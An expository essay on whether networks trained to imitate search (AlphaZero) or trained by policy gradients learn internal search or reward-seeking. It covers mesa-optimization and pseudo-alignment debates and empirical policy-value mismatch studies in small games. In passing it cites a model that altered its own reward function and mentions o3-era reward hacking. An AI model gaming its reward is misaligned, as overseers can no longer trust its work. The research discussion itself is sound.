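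Anyone who knows the temperature can recover the gap between the Q-values from the actor's probabilities. The logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the gap of 0.2. Inverting a search target would also require the prior. But Q-values of −3.0 and −3.2 would produce the same probabilities, so the level of Q can't be recovered. The level ends up in the constant that makes the target probabilities add up to 1, and Haarnoja and colleagues note that this constant drops out of the actor's gradient.

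The level can be recovered with additional information. In a deterministic environment with no discounting, the relation above implies that

V(s) = reward + V(next state) − α log π(a|s)

If the first action ends the episode with a reward of 1.0, then V = 1.0 + 0 + 0.1 × 0.13, or 1.013 again. In longer episodes, one could work backwards from the end, where V is zero. Path Consistency Learning, which *Advanced Policies* (2020) discusses, trains on the mismatch in a multi-step equation of this kind. Calculating V this way, however, requires the rewards, which the actor's probabilities don't contain.

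*Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) helps explain the missing level. It separates the training gradient of a network that learns Q directly into a policy gradient and a term that fits V. An actor with its own weights receives only the policy gradient.

Real actors satisfy the identity only approximately. O'Donoghue and colleagues derive a version of it for ordinary policy gradients with an entropy bonus, which PPO often includes. Their derivation assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and they say the relation is unlikely to hold exactly in a neural network. They still built an algorithm on it, PGQL, which computes Q-values from the actor's probabilities and a separate estimate of V, then improves the result with Q-learning (a method that trains action values directly). Across the full suite of Atari games, PGQL outperformed both a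 standard actor-critic algorithm and Q-learning, so the approximation was evidently good enough to use. But PGQL also trains the probabilities to behave like Q-values, so its success doesn't show how well ordinary actors satisfy the relation.

With continuous actions, a soft actor-critic policy is often a Gaussian (bell curve) with a mean and a spread. For Q = 5 − (a − 0.3)² and a temperature of 0.1, the ideal policy is centered on 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If the squared term is multiplied by ten, the standard deviation falls to about 0.07. The spread therefore reflects how quickly Q falls away from its peak, information that a deterministic actor discards. However, a Gaussian can't represent two separate peaks. Haarnoja and colleagues also used only the mean action in their tests, because it generally earned more reward than sampling.

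### What disappears as the temperature falls

At a temperature of 1, Q-values of 1.0 and 0.8 give action probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. At 0.01, the second action's probability is only about 2 in a billion. The gap of 0.2 can still be recovered from the logarithm of that probability, but the actor would take the action so rarely that the critic would have almost no experience from which to correct its estimate of the action's Q-value.

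At zero, the probabilities are 1 and 0, whether the gap is 2 or 0.0002. If the two actions are exactly equal, any split between them is optimal. The policy now picks the best action, like a search policy after many rounds of training on its own results. Deterministic actors are also a limiting case. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Continuous Control of Robotic Arms* (2018) cites a proof that the gradients of many random policies approach the deterministic actor's gradient as the randomness shrinks to zero.

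Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by ten. Haarnoja and colleagues found that small rewards made the policy nearly uniform and large ones made it nearly deterministic. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 could therefore mean a gap of 0.2 at a temperature of 0.1, or a gap of 2 at a temperature of 1. If the temperature is unknown, the policy shows only the relative sizes of the gaps.

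### One number against a full distribution

A search target assigns a probability to every legal move, so a position with 35 moves supplies 34 independent numbers. PPO supplies one number, the estimated advantage of the action the actor happened to take. (Deterministic methods fall in between, with one slope for each dimension of the action. A simulated humanoid that Haarnoja and colleagues used has 21.)

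The three-move position from the previous section shows the difference. The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their Q-values are 0, 0.2 and 0.5. If the actor samples A, its advantage is −0.11. For an actor that stores one adjustable score per move, the update is proportional to −0.044 for A, +0.033 for B and +0.011 for C. B rises three times as much as C, although C is the best move, because the update uses only A's negative advantage and raises the other moves in proportion to their current probabilities. Averaged over many samples of all three moves, the changes are −0.066, +0.027 and +0.039, so C rises most, whereas the search target gave C a probability of 0.79 immediately.

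The two signals thus differ mainly in how quickly they convey the comparison between moves, but they also differ when a network can't tell positions apart. In that case, an actor would learn to avoid the previous section's sacrifice, which usually loses, just as the value-trained policies of Soemers and colleagues would, whereas search targets would keep it at about 20%.

### Whether the reward becomes the policy's goal

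The return only scales a change in the weights, so a policy trained this way may not pursue it. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that by default it won't. The essay concerns policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

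Suppose an engineer trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. At those moments, the robot's network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen the computations that lead from seeing trash to throwing it away. The robot may later learn that pressing the button produces reward. But training has never strengthened a tendency to press it, and Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to develop one.

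Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object in the environment, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as such. One objection cites theorems that guarantee convergence to the reward-maximizing policy, but these assume far more thorough exploration than a real system could carry out, since a robot that tried every action in every situation would soon destroy itself.

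The argument fits the mathematics above, because the number that scales the update contains no description of its source. But Turner's conclusion is narrow. A robot that estimates how much trash each plan would clear, and picks the best plan, is not a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, even though its estimate would track the critic's return. *Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between the states an agent steers towards and the metric used to judge its success. The agent continues to steer after training ends, when the metric no longer shapes it.

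In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, partly because language models already have a concept of reward from their training data, which reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner still predicts that reward optimization won't arise spontaneously, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model altered its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. A commenter on the post suggests that models such as OpenAI's o3 pursue something in between, "solving the task," which is closer to what the reward measures than to what people intended.

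A different reply is that estimating the return can be a good way to choose actions, even if nothing rewards the estimate directly. For example, a player may roll a die up to three times, stopping after any roll, and wins the number of dollars shown on the last one. One remaining roll is worth $3.50 on average, so after the second roll the player should keep a 4 or higher. Two remaining rolls are worth $4.25, so after the first the player should keep only a 5 or 6. An actor trained on advantages could learn to compute the value of continuing, or it could just memorize the two cutoffs.

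In *When is reward ever the optimization target*, gwern makes a more general version of this reply, using an example credited to Botvinick. Two networks learn by policy gradient to choose between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The first network has no inputs and learns to always pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training, it keeps pulling left. The second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and trains on many such switches. After training, it changes levers after about five failures, even though its weights are frozen. In gwern's view, the second network has learned an algorithm of its own that models the environment and maximizes reward, so a training method that merely reinforces actions can produce a policy that optimizes.

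The second network's choice depends on reward, so it needs information about reward as input, which a chess policy lacks because it sees only the board. Even for the levers, gwern notes that a one-line rule could replace the network: repeat the last choice if past rewards total more than 5, and otherwise switch. That rule adapts to reward without estimating the return from either lever, so a policy that adapts to reward doesn't necessarily compute value.

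## Arguments about whether imitating a search produces one

Search targets and critics correct a network's outputs, whatever computation produced them. A policy that estimates outcomes and one that has cached patterns therefore receive the same training signal if they give the same move probabilities. Arguments about which kind training tends to produce must rely on the biases of the training process and the limits of the network.

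### Same moves, same loss

If two chess networks gave identical move probabilities in every training position, AlphaZero's policy loss would be the same for both, even if one matched cached patterns to typical moves and the other estimated the result of each plausible move. The policy loss depends only on the probabilities and the search target. The penalty on large weights might differ, but it measures only the size of the weights. More training positions would separate the networks only if they disagreed in some of them.

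Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. They call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

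The realistic alternative to an internal search is a set of patterns that apply to new positions. A table with a separate entry for each position seen in training could never be a mesa-optimizer, but it would be useless in most games because chess positions rarely repeat after the opening.

Neural networks have a known bias towards simple functions, which might determine whether a network trained to imitate a search becomes a search or a pattern matcher. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) attributes this bias to how a network's weights map to the function it computes. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which networks given random weights tended to compute simple true-or-false functions. Because the bias applies to functions rather than mechanisms, it can't distinguish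 a pattern matcher from a search that gives the same moves in every possible position. If the two agree only on the training positions, the bias favors whichever computes the simpler function, and it is unclear which that is in chess.

Murfet and Troiani (2025) argue in *Programs as Singularities* that the mechanism can matter even when the function is the same. They studied Turing machines, which are idealized computers, and let each entry in a machine's code vary continuously by giving it some probability of being misread. In a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, only 4 of 30 independent directions of change affected the output to second order. Two machines that compute the same function can tolerate different amounts of variation, and Bayesian inference can then favor one over the other. However, neural networks learn by gradient descent, which at best approximates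 Bayesian inference, and the result doesn't show whether a search or a set of patterns would tolerate more variation.

### Compression and diversity

Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons to expect mesa-optimizers. The first is that training favors simple policies, and a method for finding good moves can be much shorter than a list of the moves. For example, a program that solves any maze is shorter than turn-by-turn directions through one long maze. If training favored short programs strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver from a single maze. In chess, Go and shogi, a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works well across an enormous number of positions.

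The second reason is the diversity of the environment. Suppose an environment has N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimization in total. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can perform x bits of optimization for itself in each situation. Training spreads the remainder over all N situations, so each one receives

(P − f(x))/N + x

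Suppose the cost is f(x) = x², an invented function, and the budget is P = 10,000. With N = 2, the best x is 1, and the network contributes 1 bit of optimization out of about 5,000. With N = 100, the best x is 50, and the network contributes 50 bits out of 125. With N = 200, the best x is 100, and the network does all of the optimization.

The N for chess could be much smaller than its vast number of positions, because one rule about undefended pieces applies in millions of them. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of N is vague and present the formula only as a toy model.

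Even if these arguments are right, a mesa-optimizer might not have the objective of the search it imitates. Training selects for good outputs, so an internal search could serve any objective that led to similar moves in training. For example, a chess network might look a few moves ahead for ways to win material. This would usually match the search's choices but fail where the winning move gives up a piece for a long-term attack. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not reliably elsewhere.

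### The cost of searching in a single pass

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov (2022) objects that the compression argument ignores how much computation a program takes to run. Vendrov gives the example of bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is impractically slow. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's.

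When a network is trained by gradient descent, its architecture fixes the amount of computation in advance (Vendrov's example is 50 serial steps of 100 million multiply-adds each), and training adjusts the weights to make the best use of it. Computation used to consider bad moves is unavailable for recognizing good ones. A shorter program has no comparable advantage, because the network has the same number of weights regardless of the program's length.

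A network that imitates AlphaZero's search has especially little computation available, because a single pass uses about as much as one of the search's 800 simulations. If the network divided its computation evenly among ten continuations, each evaluation would get only a tenth of it and would be cruder as a result.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They expected that pressure to save time would favor heuristics that training works out in advance. They also noted that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place.

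Vendrov makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where no shortcut works as well as search. In an extreme case, every move might scramble the board with a cryptographic hash function, so that similar positions would have unrelated results. Patterns would be useless in this game, but a single pass through the network might also be too short to search it, and the network would then fail to imitate its teacher. Chess is less extreme, because many good moves follow familiar patterns while others depend on exact calculation.

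### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth argued that Vendrov's picture of search was too narrow. He points out in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022) that people planning a trip to the grocery store don't compare hundreds of complete itineraries. They find a free hour in their calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and then pick a store near where they will be. Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that can take any of a wide range of problems or goals and return a plan that solves it.

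Such a process can generate its own heuristics. Ignoring the walls of a maze makes the shortest route to the exit a straight line, and the length of that line helps decide which corridors to try first. Dropping constraints in this way works for many kinds of problems. The resulting heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance is useful for almost any destination.

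Search is also recursive. A driver planning a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can start by planning one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, using the same method. A network that could apply one search routine to many subproblems would need to store that routine only once.

Vendrov accepted the point about heuristics and became much more inclined to expect something like A*, a path-finding algorithm that uses such distance estimates. But Vendrov thought the recursion argument applied only to recurrent networks, and still rejected the compression argument.

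The remaining dispute is over which kind of simplicity training favors. Wentworth argues that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of the network's parameters free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replies that gradient descent with a penalty on large weights favors small weights rather than short programs. If most parameters were free, engineers should be able to compress a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but Vendrov estimated in 2022 that they could manage only a factor of about 2 before performance fell sharply.

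Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, answered that a network's free directions may not line up with individual parameters, so engineers may be unable to delete any one parameter. He also described work in progress suggesting that networks with fewer independent features have broader regions of low loss around them. Vendrov said that an equivalence between small weights and short descriptions would be central to the disagreement. Until someone establishes that equivalence for realistic networks, the compression argument gives only a weak reason to expect a search inside a distilled policy.

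### Fixed depth and recurrence

AlphaZero's network is feed-forward, so its input passes once through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer has its own weights, so a routine in the early layers can't run again in the later ones unless training builds a second copy there. Looking three moves ahead would require about three copies. This duplication removes most of the saving that the compression and recursion arguments rely on.

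Depth also limits how many moves ahead such a network can look. If simulating one move takes five layers, a 20-layer network could look at most four moves ahead. With 35 legal moves per position, there are about 1.5 million lines of that length. The network could follow only a few of them, so it would need good heuristics to choose which. In the diversity model, the limit on computation caps x, however large N becomes. A short, selective look-ahead could still fit within that limit, and researchers have found evidence of one in a feed-forward chess network.

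A recurrent network applies the same weights repeatedly and carries its internal state from one step to the next. It can therefore reuse one copy of a search routine over many steps, which restores the saving. Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favor mesa-optimization because the network can store intermediate results and finish a calculation later. Vendrov's objection is weaker here because additional steps provide more computation, though searching still uses up some of those steps. Researchers have found planning in recurrent networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, which is consistent with these arguments.

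Wentworth's point about heuristics applies to both architectures. Heuristics make a small search more useful in a feed-forward network, but they could also improve a policy that doesn't search at all.

### Vendrov's doubt about AlphaZero

In the discussion below the essay, Vendrov was less confident about AlphaZero's policy network than about other systems. Vendrov expected that the network didn't search, but thought it might generalize badly in the same ways as a search because it had learned to imitate one.

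A policy could inherit a search's preferences without any internal evaluation. If AlphaZero's value head overrates a certain type of attack, the search will steer towards that attack, and the policy trained to imitate it will learn to do the same. But in unfamiliar positions, a search would also find other things that the value head overrates, while a policy that had only cached the search's choices would repeat its old preference. If engineers corrected the value head, the search would change its choices immediately, but the cached policy would keep favoring the attack until they retrained it.

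Another commenter replied that the policy network "definitely performs search," perhaps more clearly than any other system of the time. The two concluded that they were probably using different definitions. Vendrov meant a process that considers many candidates before returning the best, or at least behaves as if it did, while the commenter meant something broader. A chess policy doesn't fit Wentworth's definition well either, because it receives a position but no goal, although it could contain a routine that takes subgoals such as trapping the queen.

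*Searching for Search* concedes that researchers don't really know what "search" is, and *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argues against expecting a distinct search module inside a network. But whether a policy inherits the objective doesn't depend on how search is defined. A network that estimates the results of two candidate moves and plays the better one is using the objective, even if it hardly counts as searching. Vendrov's argument is compatible with this, since it addresses search specifically and allows that gradient descent might select for internal representations of outcomes.

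### Networks that already have a search around them

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a built-in search such as MCTS might make mesa-optimizers less useful, because the program already does much of the optimization that an internal search would do. On this view, AlphaZero's network would gain little by learning to look ahead.

This argument is weaker because the policy head's loss compares its probabilities with the search's visit shares, rather than measuring how well the full program plays. A network that anticipates the search's findings therefore has a lower loss, even though the search would have found them anyway. If a short look-ahead improves that prediction, gradient descent will tend to strengthen it. The outer search may still discourage look-ahead indirectly. Since the program runs the network hundreds of times per move, engineers have a reason to keep the network small and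 fast, which leaves less room for internal calculation.

The policy also lags behind the search it imitates. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the policy as learning to bypass a computationally intensive search by predicting the move the program will eventually choose. As the policy improves, so does the search it guides, and the policy "chases this moving target." Some of the search's choices therefore remain hard to predict from familiar patterns, at least until training approaches its end point.

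### Capability and alignment in Go

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was interested in AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a way to build AI systems that stay aligned, meaning that they pursue what their designers intend. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function that captures those intentions. AlphaGo Zero instead applies a procedure that improves its policy, trains the policy to imitate the result, and repeats. According to Christiano, training converges towards a policy that the procedure leaves unchanged. If the procedure preserves alignment each time, the final policy could be both powerful and aligned. AlphaGo Zero's procedure is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Christiano doesn't expect to preserve alignment when it pursues a simple goal in the real world. He proposes giving the system more time to think instead.

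At the fixed point, the policy's probabilities match the search target, so imitation no longer loses anything. But matching outputs doesn't show whether the policy evaluates outcomes. The imitation step could also cause problems long before training reaches the fixed point. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that making this step safe was the hardest part of the approach.

Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, asks what alignment would mean for a Go program, which people usually judge only by how often it wins. An aligned but incapable program is best described as trying to win, though it loses to moderately skilled players. A capable but misaligned program skillfully steers games towards something other than winning. An engineer could build one by combining a strong tree search with a value network that rates positions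 arbitrarily. If the network rated positions with many stones in the corners highly, the search would be good at filling the corners but might lose the game.

AlphaGo Zero could have a milder version of this problem whenever its value network overrates a bad position. Mennen argues that the search steers toward such positions but also corrects their ratings, because it examines the positions that follow. On this account, searching improves both capability and alignment, while retraining the policy to imitate the search reduces both, because the network only approximates what the search found. Since the program improves overall, Mennen concludes that the gains from each search exceed the losses from the retraining that follows.

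This is an argument rather than a measured result, and a fall in capability is easier to see than a fall in alignment. A network that copies its target with small random errors will play worse, but its mistakes won't consistently favour another goal. Systematic errors can make a policy appear to have a different goal. If a policy plays the usually losing sacrifice from the earlier example 20% of the time because it can't distinguish the positions where the move works, an observer might think it was pursuing sacrifices for their own sake.

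Searching doesn't always improve alignment either. With a fixed value network, a longer search may find moves that the network rates more highly without making the program any better at winning, as the corner-filling program shows. Alignment improves through information about the actual results of games. A commenter on Christiano's post notes that every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so the results keep the policy tied to what actually wins games.

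### What repeated search can and cannot correct

Suppose the value head rates a position at +0.8 for the player to move, when its true value is −0.5. The search visits it 50 times. The first visit contributes +0.8, and the other 49 reach later positions that the network correctly rates at −0.5 from the same player's point of view. The average is (0.8 − 49 × 0.5)/50, or about −0.47, so the search has almost eliminated the error. But if the network overrates all the later positions by the same amount, the average stays at +0.8. The search can correct this error only by reaching the end of the game, and training can correct it only if enough training games include these positions.

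The search favors overrated positions, so they are likely to appear in training games, where real results can expose the mistake. Because the search tends to avoid underrated positions, the program may seldom play into them and so collect few results that would show their true value. The exploration term in the selection rule and the random noise at the root reduce this problem but don't remove it.

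Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, found large errors of this kind when they trained AlphaZero on small games with known solutions, including tic-tac-toe. They could check the value head in every legal position of these games. The program quickly learned to play optimally with search, but in some positions its value head confidently predicted a loss for a player who could force a win, or the reverse. The errors were largest in positions that training had visited rarely or never.

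In some of these positions, the policy chose a winning move although the value head predicted defeat. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment and attribute it to AlphaZero's training loss, which has no term that requires the policy and value heads to agree. Such cases don't prove that the policy ignores value, because an evaluation can be far too low overall while still ranking the moves correctly.

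Their numerical measure does compare moves. It converts the value head's ratings of the next positions into probabilities proportional to exp(v) and calculates how far the program's policy diverges from them. But this conversion favors better moves only weakly. If one of nine moves wins and the other eight lose, perfectly accurate values give the winning move a probability of only 48%, so a policy that correctly gives it 100% still counts as misaligned.

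Grupen and colleagues reduced the value head's error in unfamiliar positions by up to 50% by changing the training in two ways. The program sometimes chose its moves by value instead of by search, and it also learned from rotated, mirrored or color-swapped versions of positions on which its estimates were inconsistent. This suggests that the errors had persisted through repeated search partly because the data it produced was not varied enough.

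Search can hide weaknesses in a policy. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that an AlphaZero program played optimally with search, but its policy network played suboptimally alone. Mennen argues that distillation doesn't need to be perfect as long as the next round of search corrects the problems it causes. If an operator switches off the search after training, any errors from the last round of imitation will affect play uncorrected.

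## How distilled networks play without their search

In 2017, Silver and colleagues measured how much AlphaGo Zero's strength depended on its search. They entered two versions of the fully trained program in a tournament. One searched for 5 seconds per move, probably long enough for thousands of simulations. The other ran the network once per move and played the move with the highest probability. The version with search reached an Elo rating of 5,185, and the version without it reached 3,055.

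A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. But the network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which implies it would win about 37% of games against that program. AlphaGo Fan ran its search on 176 graphics processors, so the newer network played almost as well with a single pass per move as the older program did with a large search.

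Networks that play chess without search are now strong too. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games, where Stockfish, a leading chess engine, had rated every legal move. The network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, but only about 2300 against other programs.

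Such ratings fit both explanations of what a network has learned. A network could win many games by estimating the result of each candidate move, or by using a very large stock of patterns, for which the 29 million games in AlphaGo Zero's longer training run provide enough material. Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in training, although human beginners learn them early. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. The delay could have occurred because a network that relies on patterns would need one that includes the distant stone, or because a network that calculates would need enough layers to follow the chase.

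A distilled network's mistakes are better evidence than its rating of whether it inherited the search's objective. A policy that lacks a pattern for some position should go wrong mainly in unfamiliar positions, while one that misjudges outcomes should go wrong wherever the misjudged feature appears, even in familiar positions. The second kind of mistake is harder to interpret, because a policy that only copies moves will also repeat the misjudgments of the search that trained it.

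### Learning from values or from chosen moves

Ruoss and colleagues also trained similar transformers on three targets. One network learned action values and another learned state values, both expressed as the chance of winning. The third learned only which move Stockfish chose.

The networks also choose their moves differently. The action-value network rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest. The state-value network rates the position after every legal move, which amounts to looking one move ahead. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so these two networks each run about 30 times per turn, while the network trained on chosen moves runs once.

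When all three networks learned from the same games, the action-value network was the strongest and the chosen-move network the weakest. But the action-value network had more training examples, because each position gave it one for every legal move and gave the other two only one each. When all three had the same number of examples, the two value-trained networks were about equally strong, and the chosen-move network was still well behind.

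The networks trained on values play better than the one trained on chosen moves, as expected, since a label that names one move omits how much worse the alternatives are. But the value-trained networks learn to evaluate outcomes directly, so their strength doesn't show that imitation produces an evaluator. The chosen-move network's weakness doesn't show that it has no internal evaluation either, because it also had far less computation per turn. AlphaZero's policy head falls somewhere between these cases because it is trained on visit shares, which carry more information than a single chosen move.

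### Training with only one of the two losses

Removing either moves or results from AlphaZero's training is another way to separate their influence. Wang (2021), in *Searching by learning*, trained small two-headed networks on the policy loss alone, the value loss alone, their sum or their product. The games were Othello, Connect Four and Gobang (lining up stones, here four in a row), each on 5×5 and 6×6 boards. Wang repeated every setting eight times, with searches of 100 simulations per move.

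In 5×5 Othello, training on the policy loss alone reduced that loss to about 0.6, while the value head's squared error settled at 1.0. A head that always output 0 would have the same error if every game ended in a win or a loss. In 5×5 Connect Four, the same training reduced the value error from 1.0 to about 0.2, even though the loss did not include it.

The Connect Four result is weak evidence that imitation taught the network to evaluate positions. If most games between the improving players ended in draws, a value head with outputs near 0 would have a small error without distinguishing one position from another. The Othello result is equally weak evidence that imitation didn't teach this, because the shared trunk might have contained value information that the untrained value head wasn't set up to read. A better test would freeze the trunk and train a new value head on it, which is essentially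 what a probe does.

Wang also tracked playing strength. In 5×5 Othello, ratings rose fastest with the policy loss alone. In 6×6 Othello, they rose much faster with the two combined losses than with either single loss. In 6×6 Connect Four, players trained on the value loss alone improved clearly, while those trained on the policy loss alone soon stopped improving. These ratings come from games between versions from the same training run, and Wang warns that they aren't comparable across runs. Wang nevertheless concludes that the best loss depends on the game and usually isn't the sum of policy and value losses that AlphaZero uses.

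On a board with 25 squares, a search of 100 simulations can often reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the actual result. The search then brings the objective into the training targets without help from the value head, so a program can improve for a while even when its value head learns nothing. All of Wang's players kept their search, so their ratings don't measure how well a network trained on one loss would play without it.

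### Measuring contradictions between policy and value

Researchers can check whether the two heads of a network trained on both losses agree. Grupen and colleagues did this in games with known solutions, and Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, describes the work in detail.

In tic-tac-toe, each trained program using search soon drew consistently in 1,000 games against a perfect opponent, the best result possible. When the researchers repeated the games without search, so that the policy network chose moves alone, the programs did considerably worse.

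Part of this drop may come from how the network chose its moves. AlphaGo Zero's network always played its most probable move in the tournament, but here the program sampled moves from the policy's probabilities. If a policy gave bad moves a 5% probability and moved four times per game, sampling would produce at least one bad move in about 19% of games. Playing the most probable move would have avoided these errors.

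The search also hid errors in the value head. In about 4% of all legal tic-tac-toe positions, AlphaZero's value head confidently predicted the wrong winner, with a squared error above 3 out of a possible 4.

Grupen and colleagues measured contradictions by the divergence between the value head's ratings and the search's visit shares, not the policy head's output. The divergence can therefore be high even when the two heads agree, if the search has corrected a poor value estimate. The dissertation calls direct contradictions between the two heads frequent, but it reports average divergences rather than the number of contradictory positions.

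Larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so the researchers looked for positions the value head misjudged. They had a trained program play itself 100,000 times in each game, always choosing the move its search rated *least* likely, and collected the endgame positions where the value head's squared error was above 1. They then compared ordinary AlphaZero with the version they had trained on more varied positions.

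| Game | Positions collected | Squared value error, before and after | Divergence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63, 1.20 | 1.41, 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36, 1.29 | 0.98, 0.43 |

The changed training reduced the divergence by 76% in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 56.5% in Connect Four. The value errors fell by 55% and 45% but remained large. If the true result is a win (+1), a squared error of 2.63 corresponds to an estimate of about −0.6, and an error of 1.20 to about −0.1, so typical estimates for won positions went from a likely loss to roughly even. These positions were chosen because AlphaZero had misjudged them, so its average errors over all positions would be lower.

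The drop in divergence is hard to interpret because divergence can be high even when a program's values are accurate. If one of the seven columns in a Connect Four position wins and the other six lose, a program with perfect values that always played the winning column would have a divergence of 0.59, higher than the average of 0.43 under the changed training. Less decisive policies can have lower divergence, so part of the improvement may have come from policies that spread their probability more widely.

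In another tic-tac-toe comparison, Grupen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero that started its games from random positions, which exposed it to the whole game. Although its value head made almost no large errors, the measured divergence between its policy and its values was higher than in ordinary AlphaZero.

### Missing patterns or wrong evaluations

The value errors in tic-tac-toe were largest in rarely visited positions, so they resemble missing entries in a cache. But they are also errors of evaluation, because they occurred in the value head's estimates. In the larger games, three separately trained programs misjudged the same collected positions. This suggests that the errors came from something the training runs shared, such as which positions they rarely visited, rather than from chance differences between networks.

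Errors in familiar positions need another explanation. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero's moves with exact solutions of Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned top-left corner loses. The programs appear to have played with search, so the results describe the whole system and not the policy alone.

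On square Chomp boards, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length. The player then answers each move in the row with the same move in the column, and vice versa. In the example games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero followed this strategy perfectly. The strategy requires no estimate of who is winning, so perfect play here doesn't distinguish a network that evaluates positions from one that has learned a single rule.

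Rectangular boards have no comparably simple strategy. AlphaZero chose an optimal move in 61% of the positions where one was defined on a 9×10 board, and in 47% on a 10×11 board. Its opening move was a mistake in all 60 games it played on each board.

Each Chomp program trained on 7,000 games, and every game includes the opening position, so a lack of examples can't explain the mistake. A search of 800 simulations can't work through all the continuations from a full board, so it relies on the network's estimates, which evidently led it to the wrong move. The policy then seems to have copied this evaluation error. The training runs were short, and longer ones might have corrected it.

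In Connect Four, AlphaZero matched the solver on 78.5% of moves in 60 games, but it made at least one mistake in every game. The first mistake came, on average, within the opening two moves. In one example game, AlphaZero started in a column that lets the opponent force a win, although the first player can force a win by starting in the center. Some of the other mismatches may be less serious, because the solver scores faster wins higher while AlphaZero's objective treats all wins as equal. A move that wins more slowly can therefore count as a mistake.

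Kong and colleagues also found that the results of training games could be misleading. In 117 of 814 Connect Four positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. Training on such games would train the value head to rate these positions as good, which may be correct for games between two copies of AlphaZero but is wrong under perfect play.

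To see whether a better training signal would help, the researchers added a loss that rewarded the policy for choosing the solver's moves. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the new program played all 60 games perfectly but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that it may have become unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches. But the samples were small, and the pattern reversed on the 9×10 board, where the program chose correctly in all 34 random positions but played only 34 of 60 full games without a mistake.

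In Connect Four, the additional loss gave the policy better targets, which raised the match rate to 84.9% and delayed the first mistake to around the sixth move, but the network still played no perfect games. Giving the Chomp network the three most recent positions instead of one didn't improve its play.

Strong programs can miss forced wins in four-in-a-row, a game in which players place pieces on a grid and try to connect four. In *Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero*, Lin, Lake and Ma (2024) trained AlphaZero agents whose eight best versions were rated about 90 Elo points above the strongest human player tested. They gave the agents 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves, and the agents failed to find the win in 45% of them. The failure rate is 93% in a workshop version of the study, so the exact figure is uncertain.

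In some puzzles, the agents blocked the opponent instead of building their own threats. A repeated preference for defense would suggest a wrong evaluation more than a set of unrelated gaps, but Lin and colleagues report it only for some cases. They also added a value function based on human play, which raised accuracy by 13%. The function included features, such as two pieces in a row, that they had not found clearly represented in the network. The improvement is consistent with the agents' evaluation having been incomplete, but it doesn't show whether the policy or the value output was deficient, because they added the function to both.

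*Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (2022) found that as AlphaZero trained on a game, its value estimates and planning depth both improved, and that both made it a stronger player. A program can therefore play better because of better evaluation or deeper search, even if its policy stays the same.

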